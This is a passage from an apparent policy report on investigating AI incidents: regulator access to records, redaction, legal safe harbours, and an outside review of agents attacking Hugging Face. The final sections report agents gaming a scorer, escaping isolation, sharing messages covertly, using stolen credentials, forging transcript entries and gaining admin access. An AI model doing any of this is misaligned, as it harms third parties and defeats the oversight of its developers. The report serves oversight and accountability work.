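The UK AI Security Institute also has no legal power to demand a model or its records, and negotiates access with each developer. But it can get better evidence than a regulator that has such a power, because it runs many tests itself. In the capture-the-flag exercise with Mythos 5, the Institute set the task and controlled the internet connection. A tester with that control can record the agent's actions directly, and needs the developer mainly for what it can't observe, such as the training history. The Institute sees only its own tests, though, so if the same model misbehaves in the developer's internal work,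 it has to ask for the records, and the developer can refuse.

### Medicines: checking the analysis or reading it

Medicines regulators have faced this choice for decades, and those in the US and Europe have chosen differently. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug normally submits the data on each patient in its main trials, in a standard electronic format. The FDA's statisticians can rerun the company's analysis, try other methods and look for patients the company left out. The European Medicines Agency has long relied mainly on clinical study reports, which are detailed but contain the company's own analysis. In September 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data. It planned to cover about ten applications over up to two years and then consider whether analysing such data was worth the effort.

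Individual patient records first gave the FDA a reason to doubt a manufacturer's conclusion about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, and later a reason to accept it. The manufacturer had run a large trial to find out whether the drug harmed the heart, and reported no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart disease. In 2010 an FDA reviewer went through individual patients' case forms and argued that the researchers had handled some of them in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted sales and ordered an independent reassessment of the trial, which researchers at Duke University carried out. Their results were close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions.

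Two differences limit the comparison. A drug company can't sell its product until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong incentive to supply whatever the agency asks for. The AI Act doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Trial data also arrive in a format that the FDA's software can read, whereas each AI developer stores transcripts in its own way. The AI Office could reduce the second difference by publishing a standard format before it needs the data.

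### Air accidents: the manufacturer joins the investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, can enter property, examine records and issue subpoenas. Under its party system, the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline usually send engineers to join the groups that gather facts, but lawyers and insurers may not represent them. The companies can propose findings at the end, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause. It publishes much of the factual evidence, with special secrecy rules for cockpit recordings.

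An AI investigation could use the same division of labour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers could have explained the log formats and helped rebuild the timeline, while investigators chose which logs to examine and wrote the analysis. The engineers might steer the investigation away from their employer's mistakes. Including engineers from Hugging Face, the victim, would reduce this risk, because Hugging Face has its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI.

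The NTSB's powers also have limits, since a subpoena can't produce a record that nobody made or kept. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the Board wanted the paperwork for earlier work on that panel, but Boeing could not find any and had overwritten the security camera footage. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the evidence it was gathering because the company had given journalists non-public details of the investigation. The NTSB could still compel Boeing to supply records. An AI regulator that admits developers as participants should likewise be able to cut off their access to evidence and still compel them to supply records.

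### Can a small office read the records?

A common objection is that regulators would receive more data than they could handle. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph reports that the civil society group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

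Regulators could not realistically read a developer's whole archive. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If 40 officials each read 50 transcripts every working day, a very optimistic rate given how long some transcripts are, they would need about 21 years. The records of a single incident are much more manageable. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. At one minute per action, one person could review them in about seven working weeks, and a team could do it in days.

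For larger collections, a regulator can take a sample. Suppose a developer classifies millions of flagged transcripts as harmless, and officials choose 300 of these at random to read in full. If the developer misclassified a share r of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − r)³⁰⁰

With a random sample of 300 transcripts, officials would have a 99.8% chance of noticing if the developer got 2% wrong. They would have only about a 26% chance if it got 0.1% wrong, which would be 9,200 of the 9.2 million transcripts. A random sample is therefore a good test of whether a developer's review was careless but a poor way to find rare, serious events. To find those, officials need to search the archive for particular signs, such as contact with a victim's server. They should also draw the sample themselves from a complete list of runs, because these probabilities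 don't hold if the developer picks the transcripts.

Officials can search an archive without copying it. FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran a trial and compare the submitted data with patients' original records. AI Office staff could likewise visit a developer, run their own searches on its systems and take only what they need. This would be cheaper and expose less private data than moving millions of transcripts to Brussels. But since Articles 91 and 92 don't mention inspecting premises, the Office might need the developer's agreement.

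The Commission can also hire outside experts for evaluations under Article 92. It can choose them through an open call or directly appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of independent advisers. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own team. The rules on independence could shrink it further, because the Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about reading agent transcripts often learned by working with developers. METR, for example, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate its cybersecurity incidents. The rules don't automatically exclude such experts, so the Commission could still appoint METR to examine another developer's model if it judged METR independent enough.

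## Redacting and protecting sensitive evidence

Developers usually redact incident records before sharing them, often with good reason, because a transcript can contain a user's medical questions or a working method of breaking into someone's server. But every redaction removes something the recipient could have checked, and the developer usually chooses what to redact. A recipient can limit the loss by asking what harm each redaction prevents and whether a smaller one would be enough.

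### What needs protecting, and for whom

Users' personal data is the most familiar reason for redaction. Deleting names and account numbers often fails to protect users, because the rest of the text can identify them. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. OpenAI (2025) cited the episode in a US court when it objected to handing over ChatGPT conversations. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT to help draft a police complaint. The text contained the names of the user's children even without any account details.

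If a user has nothing to do with the incident, the developer can cut the whole passage about them and state how long it was. If the user is relevant, a consistent placeholder such as "Person A" hides the name but still shows, for example, that the agent emailed the same person twice, which blacking out every name would hide. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, where there may be no user to protect.

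A chain of thought can also contain trade secrets. Several developers show users only a summary of it, partly because rivals could train their own models on the original. Such training takes many examples, so a few pages of reasoning from one incident would help a rival very little. The developer can release the reasoning around the decisive steps word for word and remove only details such as the name of an unreleased tool. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality can read the rest.

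Dangerous technical detail threatens people outside the dispute. If an agent found a way into a widely used program, publishing its commands could help criminals repeat the attack. The developer can remove the commands and keep the type of flaw, the number of attempts and the result. This redaction should usually have an end date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a developer could restore the commands on a similar schedule. Instructions for making a pathogen would have to stay secret for much longer, because nobody can fix the weakness they exploit.

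The organisation that an agent entered may also want to stay anonymous, as some did when Anthropic disclosed its incidents in October. Replacing its name and web address with a label is enough for the public, but a regulator needs the real name to compare the developer's transcript with the victim's logs. The victim should receive everything about its own systems, and its customers may need to know if the agent took their data.

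Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason to redact a raw record, since the facts that would embarrass a developer are often the ones the recipient most needs. The developer can reasonably withhold its lawyers' advice and replace the names of junior engineers with their job titles. But removing the line showing that somebody ignored a warning would shield the company from the investigation.

Developers also worry that others could obtain the file from the government, since journalists, rivals and litigants can request records under freedom-of-information laws. The US federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The EU's equivalent has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, although an overriding public interest can defeat the EU exceptions. A developer can give the regulator an uncut copy and still use these exemptions by marking the sensitive passages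 and explaining why they are sensitive, so that officials know what to remove if someone requests the file.

### Methods and what they do to checking

A developer can protect sensitive evidence by changing the text, or by leaving it intact and restricting who can read or quote it. Restricting readers usually preserves more of the evidence.

| Method | What the reader can still check | What the reader loses |
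|---|---|---|
| Labelled deletion | Where something is missing, how much and for what stated reason | The content |
| Consistent placeholders | Whether the same person or server appears again | The identity, and any comparison with outside records |
| Paraphrase | The general course of events | The exact words, including signs of doubt or awareness |
| Limit on quoted passages | The investigator can check everything; the public sees selected extracts | The public can't tell whether the extracts are typical |
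| Reading on the developer's premises | Everything, if the reader has enough time and suitable search tools | A copy to re-examine later or show to another expert |
| Access tiers | Everything, for the few people with full access | Everyone else has to rely on those people |
| Statement that nothing important is missing | Who made the judgement and what it covers | Any way to test the judgement directly |

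Paraphrase is the riskiest of these methods because the developer replaces evidence with its own interpretation. Quotation limits let the investigator see the unaltered evidence but restrict what the investigator can show others. OpenAI's limit had this effect in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Access tiers are common among organisations that handle several developers' secrets. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to projects closed to most of its own staff. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. A redacted incident report carries a similar risk. If it names four of the five companies an agent contacted, readers may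 easily guess the fifth.

In August METR (2026) published a simpler scheme with four classes of company data:

1. Published material, such as transcripts that anyone can read.
2. Unpublished results and transcripts from public models.
3. Results and transcripts from private models, or ones that include a hidden chain of thought.
4. Highly sensitive business information, including training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

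Internal incidents are therefore classified with a company's most valuable secrets. That is a sensible precaution for an evaluator that depends on developers' trust, but it shouldn't determine how much a regulator or the public learns about an incident. The class also includes information that varies widely in sensitivity. The fact that an agent submitted a visa form is much less sensitive than the method used to train the agent.

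METR's experience also shows that a careful recipient can make mistakes. It accidentally put some private-model data from the third class in a database meant only for less sensitive material. A bug in its public transcript viewer then made it possible for outsiders to query that data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same entry point in May, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private. Developers can fairly cite such cases when they ask a regulator to read records at the developer's premises or to keep fewer copies.

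### One transcript in four versions

The transcript below is invented. A developer asked an agent to book a room on a practice copy of a library's website, but the agent used the real site. "Heron" is the developer's confidential scheduling software.

| Step | Original | Regulator | Another developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, tool result | "10:04:12. Practice site returned error 503. Heron set retry limit to 4." | Unchanged | "10:04:12. Practice site returned error 503. [Internal tool] set retry limit to 4." | "The practice site failed to load." |
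| 12, reasoning | "Larkfield Library's page looks like the real site. I have to finish by 10:15, so I'll treat it as the practice copy." | Unchanged | "[Library]'s page looks like the real site. I have to finish by 10:15, so I'll treat it as the practice copy." | Same as for another developer |
| 13, action | "Found Maya Osei's library card, no. 20417, in shared folder. Signed in. Site did not ask for a PIN." | "Found [Person A]'s library card, [number], in shared folder. Signed in. Site did not ask for a PIN." | "Found [Person A]'s library card in shared folder. Signed in. [Security detail withheld until the library repairs it.]" | "Signed in with another person's library card. [Security detail withheld until the library repairs it.]" |
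| 14, action | "10:06:40. Booked Room 2 for 3 pm." | Unchanged | "10:06:40. Booked a room." | "Booked a room on the real site." |

The regulator can ask the library for its server log and look for a booking at 10:06:40 without knowing Maya Osei's name. The other developer doesn't need to know which library was involved to build a test with the same ingredients: a broken practice site, a deadline and a card that the agent could find. The library should get its own copy at once, including the card number and the missing PIN check, so that it can cancel the booking and fix the site.

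Step 12 is the most important line, and all three redacted versions keep its wording. If the developer had paraphrased it for the public as "The model mistook the real site for the practice copy," that would have protected nobody, and it would have hidden that the model noticed the site looked real and carried on because of the deadline.

Someone outside the developer should see the original, as the retry limit shows. Readers lose nothing when the name "Heron" is removed from this seemingly harmless technical detail. But if the scheduler had also sent the agent a warning that it would lose points for stopping, the scheduler would be part of the cause, and the developer would have to describe what it does.

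### METR's criteria for judging redactions

An outsider who has seen both versions of a document can tell other readers whether the cuts matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did this in March for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had assessed the risk that the model would take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and it gave METR the text with nothing blacked out. METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

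- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether a missing passage bore on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released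 part of one passage with little downside.

Anthropic then reviewed METR's own report before publication. The two had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could ask for redactions or veto publication entirely. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model, and stated that the lost information was "not load-bearing" for any of its major conclusions. METR wants future agreements to let the developer request redactions but not veto publication in general. Its statements about redactions would then be more convincing, because readers could be sure that an unfavourable review would also have been published.

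The criteria cover only what a developer redacts, but a developer can also leave a fact out of the document from the start. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. In one answer, it disclosed that an automated check of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each of these answers in the report. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible mark, so a reviewer of an incident report should also ask what the developer knew and chose not to write down.

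### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case shows how badly an argument about redaction can go when the two sides don't trust each other. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over its use of news articles, and other news organisations joined it. They wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

According to OpenAI's court filing, the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million, which they chose from a list of basic data such as dates. OpenAI began retrieving the conversations and removing identifying details.

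In October 2025 the news organisations demanded the whole sample. OpenAI proposed to search it for conversations related to their articles and hand over only those. The news organisations themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. They refused to negotiate search terms, arguing that the terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

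OpenAI cited an earlier case about a weight-loss app, in which the judge ordered a keyword search and refused to give the plaintiffs the unrelated chats of 2,500 users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang cited an earlier case in which Anthropic had to hand over a whole sample of five million records, though OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered it voluntarily.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), Wang had found that even conversations without news articles were relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the news organisations' work, which matters to OpenAI's defence that its copying was "fair use". Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy,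 but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected that privacy well enough. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

Incident investigators also need records that look irrelevant, such as uneventful runs. A keyword search finds only the misbehaviour somebody thought to search for. But OpenAI has a good reason to object, because nearly all of the 20 million conversations are private and contain no news content. An AI regulator could avoid much of this conflict by searching the logs on the developer's computers.

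The dispute continued after the court's order because OpenAI still controlled the redaction. On 15 January Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and postponed a decision on penalties.

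The news organisations asked for penalties again on 9 July. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote their claim that the company "chose obstruction". Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports their allegation that about 19 billion automatic redactions, an average of 950 per conversation, made the 20 million conversations almost useless. They also say that OpenAI had already searched two older samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, while it was telling the court how difficult such searches were. Those samples add up to the 88 million in the March order. OpenAI denies hiding evidence and says that the news organisations are trying to get at unrelated private conversations.

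If the figure of 19 billion is right, the software must have removed a great deal besides names and addresses. But the motion is one side's account, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on it. The main case was also undecided on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Few victims of an AI incident could afford to obtain records through litigation like this. The *Times* alone has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity.

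In September, two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action alleging that the company had misled them, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, suggests the simpler protection of collecting less data and deleting it sooner. That would work well for ordinary conversations but badly for agents, whose incidents can take months to discover.

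### Why candour is legally risky

Redaction can't help when a developer is afraid to write down what went wrong. Suppose an engineer writes, "We saw the same failure in March and decided not to fix it." Other developers would learn from this that the failure recurs and needs attention, but a plaintiff could use it to show that the company knew about the danger, which is often the hardest part of a negligence case to prove.

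A company that writes a candid report bears the legal cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the report would prevent $20 million of future damage, of which only $2 million would have fallen on the company. If it also raises the company's chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by five percentage points, it costs the company $5 million on average. That is more than the $2 million it saves, so the company is better off with a vague report. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack makes this risk easy to imagine. Reporting more might also raise a company's insurance premiums, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes estimating insurance risks among the uses of incident information.

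Companies often have their lawyers commission an internal investigation to protect it from disclosure, but this doesn't always work. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court made the bank give its forensic report to the customers who were suing it. A law firm had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. A cautious lawyer might respond by asking investigators to present their findings orally, which would leave regulators and other developers without a written report.

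### Legal protections compared

Other fields have tried to encourage candour by restricting how people can use safety information. The protections differ mainly in whether they cover the raw record or the analysis.

| Protection | What it restricts | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recordings (US) | The NTSB may not publish the recording | Relevant parts of the transcript; a court can order more, under restrictions, if a fair trial requires it |
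| Voluntary aviation reports (US) | Penalties for the person who reports, and disclosure of that person's identity | The safety lesson, without names |
| Patient-safety privilege (US) | Use in most lawsuits of analysis that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | Medical records and other original documents |
| California's SB 53 | Release of incident reports under the state's public-records law | The report, to state and federal officials; the developer's own logs, to a court |
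| GovAI's proposed safe harbour | Use of candid, early reports against the developer, in ways the pilot would define | Whatever the pilot leaves unprotected |

Cockpit recordings are protected because they capture people's voices, sometimes in their last minutes. Investigators can hear everything, while the public gets the parts of the transcript that help explain the accident. A similar rule would suit users' private conversations with an AI system, but it would be much less suitable for an agent's tool calls, which contain few private words and are often the best evidence of what happened.

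US law also prevents anyone from using the NTSB's report on an accident's probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but plaintiffs can still use factual material that its investigators collected. This rule makes it easier for a manufacturer to help the investigation, since the NTSB's finding can't decide a later trial.

Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, so the reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish the reporter. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and doesn't keep a copy. According to the website TinyFish, the FAA waives fines for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or repeat offenders. A separate law lets the FAA keep voluntarily supplied safety data confidential if releasing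 it would discourage people from supplying more. AI developers would be harder to anonymise, because so few companies train frontier models that a description of an incident might identify the company.

The patient-safety privilege, which Congress created in 2005, is the closest match for AI incidents. A hospital can write a frank analysis for a patient safety organisation, a body that studies medical errors, and an injured patient's lawyers generally can't obtain it, though they can still get the medical records and question the staff. A similar privilege for AI would protect the engineer's sentence about the failure in March but leave the transcripts, change logs and test results available to a court. People would dispute the boundary, as they have with hospitals. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that hospitals couldn't use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law already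 required them to keep. An AI law should state that its mandatory reports fall outside the protection.

SB 53 offers much less protection. The text that CounselStack reproduces exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The law limits access to people with a specific need to know, but only for reports on internal use. Because the exemption applies to reports of critical safety incidents, it might not cover a voluntary report about an event below the legal threshold, such as the Hugging Face hack. A cautious developer could conclude that it is safer to report only what the law requires.

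GovAI would combine its safe-harbour pilot with independent investigations of serious cases. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection developers would need before they reported more candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give them a reason to keep reporting even when an incident was embarrassing.

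### Does protection shield wrongdoing?

Critics of safe harbours worry that a company could avoid the consequences of its misconduct by being the first to report it. It might release an unsafe agent, wait for it to cause damage, and then file a report that nobody could use against it. The people the agent harmed would lose evidence they need to claim compensation, and other companies would learn that carelessness carries little penalty.

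A narrow safe harbour largely answers this objection. It can protect the analysis a developer writes for the report while leaving the underlying facts and logs open to courts and regulators. A victim could still use emails and transcripts that existed before the report to prove what the agent did and what the company knew. The exceptions in the aviation scheme are also worth copying, particularly those for crimes and deliberate violations.

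This answer holds only if the logs still exist. If a developer has deleted them, its protected report may be the only evidence left, and the safe harbour would then shield that evidence, as its critics fear. A developer should therefore qualify for protection only if it preserves the complete record and tells victims promptly. It should lose that protection if it repeatedly reports the same failure without fixing it.

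## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, read unredacted transcripts. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and finished with about 1,300, and their understanding of the incident changed considerably along the way.

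### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning to isolate them from one another and the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents also used that service to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face.

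According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on its production systems, reached some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

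Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company had detected the intrusion with the help of AI and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These details from the raw records connected the two investigations, which might have taken much longer if each company had told the other only that it had had a security incident.

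OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement in the incident on 21 July. Within days, other AI executives were asking for more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study. OpenAI promised a technical report, and on 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood would assess how the models had behaved.

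### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), when they arrived on 29 July they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which came late on the last day of the visit. In its draft of 1 August, METR warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know enough about how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing.

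Many of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. After reassembling the pieces, the team counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

On 5 and 6 August, the team worked with the same set of about 285 transcripts, which had only approximate start and end times. The researchers estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they later tested the method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, although one estimate was about nine hours off. They also began matching messages with the agents that had written and read them. They learned more about how the agents had reasoned about ethical limits, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation had been.

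OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the visit of 15 and 16 August, it used a simpler rule, similar to one METR had proposed. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board and supplied all 1,196 matches. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300 transcripts.

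With these, the team could see that the attack had grown out of a much larger effort to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they put most of their joint effort into finding a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents obtained the flags.

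From the larger set, the researchers also learned in mid-August that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a name, usually that of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Also in mid-August, the team found false entries in the transcripts. Agents had been experimenting with ways to disguise their actions from the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed clear evidence of it. All the cases the team noticed were small and obvious tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. An earlier search for deception had missed these entries. If they were equally common in the earlier set, about 20 of its 285 transcripts contained some, so the larger set probably only partly explains the discovery. The team also had to run a search designed to find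 them.

### Testing how much was missing

The researchers used the message board to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. Agents had written all the messages, so a complete set of transcripts should show each one being written. On the visit of 5 and 6 August, the team drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and judged that 15 concerned the attack. It traced only three of the 15 to the agents that wrote them.

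Three out of 15 is 20%, but such a small sample is compatible with a wide range of values. Suppose that the supplied transcripts contained a share p of all the attack messages. The probability of tracing three or fewer out of 15 would be

Σₖ₌₀³ C(15, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of 15. This probability falls to 2.5% when p is about 48%. The probability of tracing three or more falls to 2.5% when p is about 4%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 4% to 48%. METR could reasonably say that it had a minority of the activity, but the sample couldn't show how small a minority.

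The table compares this test with the later ones. The intervals in the last column use the same method.

| Test | Messages in the sample | Transcripts searched | Share traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test in early August | 15 about the attack | About 285 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's more detailed search | The same 15 | About 285 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger test | About 300 very clearly about the attack | About 285 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
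| METR's final test, traced to an exact action | 100 on any subject | About 1,300 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| METR's final test, traced at least to an agent | The same 100 | About 1,300 | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |

The intervals account for sampling error, but not for authors the search missed. OpenAI traced twice as many of the same 15 messages by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly, so a poor search can make a set of records look less complete than it is. OpenAI's larger test also missed some authors, and the company estimated the true share at roughly 30%. Even so, most of the activity was missing from the transcripts it had supplied.

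The samples also differ in scope, since the tests on the 285 transcripts looked only at messages about the attack and METR's final sample included every subject. If the proportion was the same as before, about 15 of METR's 100 messages would have concerned the attack. Even if METR had traced all 15, the 95% interval for attack messages alone would start at 78%. The true share is probably much higher, because OpenAI had selected the new transcripts by whether they mentioned the board, and there is no obvious reason why that search would have missed attack messages in particular.

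For six messages in the final test, METR could identify the likely agent but not the action. In most of these cases, the transcript ended too early or lost some activity when the agent's virtual computer was reset. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that those transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A separate estimate based on the resets gave a similar result. The 95% figure is a fair best estimate, though with a sample of 100, the true figure could be slightly lower.

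These tests don't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. Some agents shared files through outside services, for example, although METR's searches suggested that this was a small part of their communication. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the service that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

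The early test probably helped METR get better evidence, because putting a number on the missing records made them much harder to ignore. On 3 August METR had asked for a broader set of records, but offered to carry on without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the records would take substantial time. In its draft of 7 August, METR wrote that it had records of only a minority of the relevant activity and might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, confirmed the shortfall, and on 12 August invited METR back to see a more complete set.

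### What the team couldn't examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs.

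OpenAI's own report gives a regulator good reason to ask whether the company could have prevented the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the software service as an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. By 4 July, the agents were so active that the service broke down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response at that time didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. That may be true, but an outsider would need internal messages and interviews to check it, and the question was outside the investigation's scope.

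The team also had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't rerun parts of the incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face relies heavily on their chains of thought, so it deserves some caution.

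The transcripts were difficult to read even with full access, because many were several million tokens long. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and decades to read all 1,300 transcripts. The researchers instead had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. METR took no payment for the work.

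The AI readers made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis in total, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

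GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second opinion, another AI reader replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it.

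METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed. This weakens METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because the finding depends on searches by the same model. In future investigations, a model from another developer could reread a sample of the transcripts, if the companies could agree on how to protect them.

The evidence also stayed at OpenAI's offices. The accidental exposure of private-model data at METR shows why a developer might insist on this, but the restriction prevented the researchers from returning to the transcripts while they were finishing the report. They describe one agent that others had pressed to sacrifice its own task for the group, but they couldn't confirm whether it did.

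### Thirty excerpts

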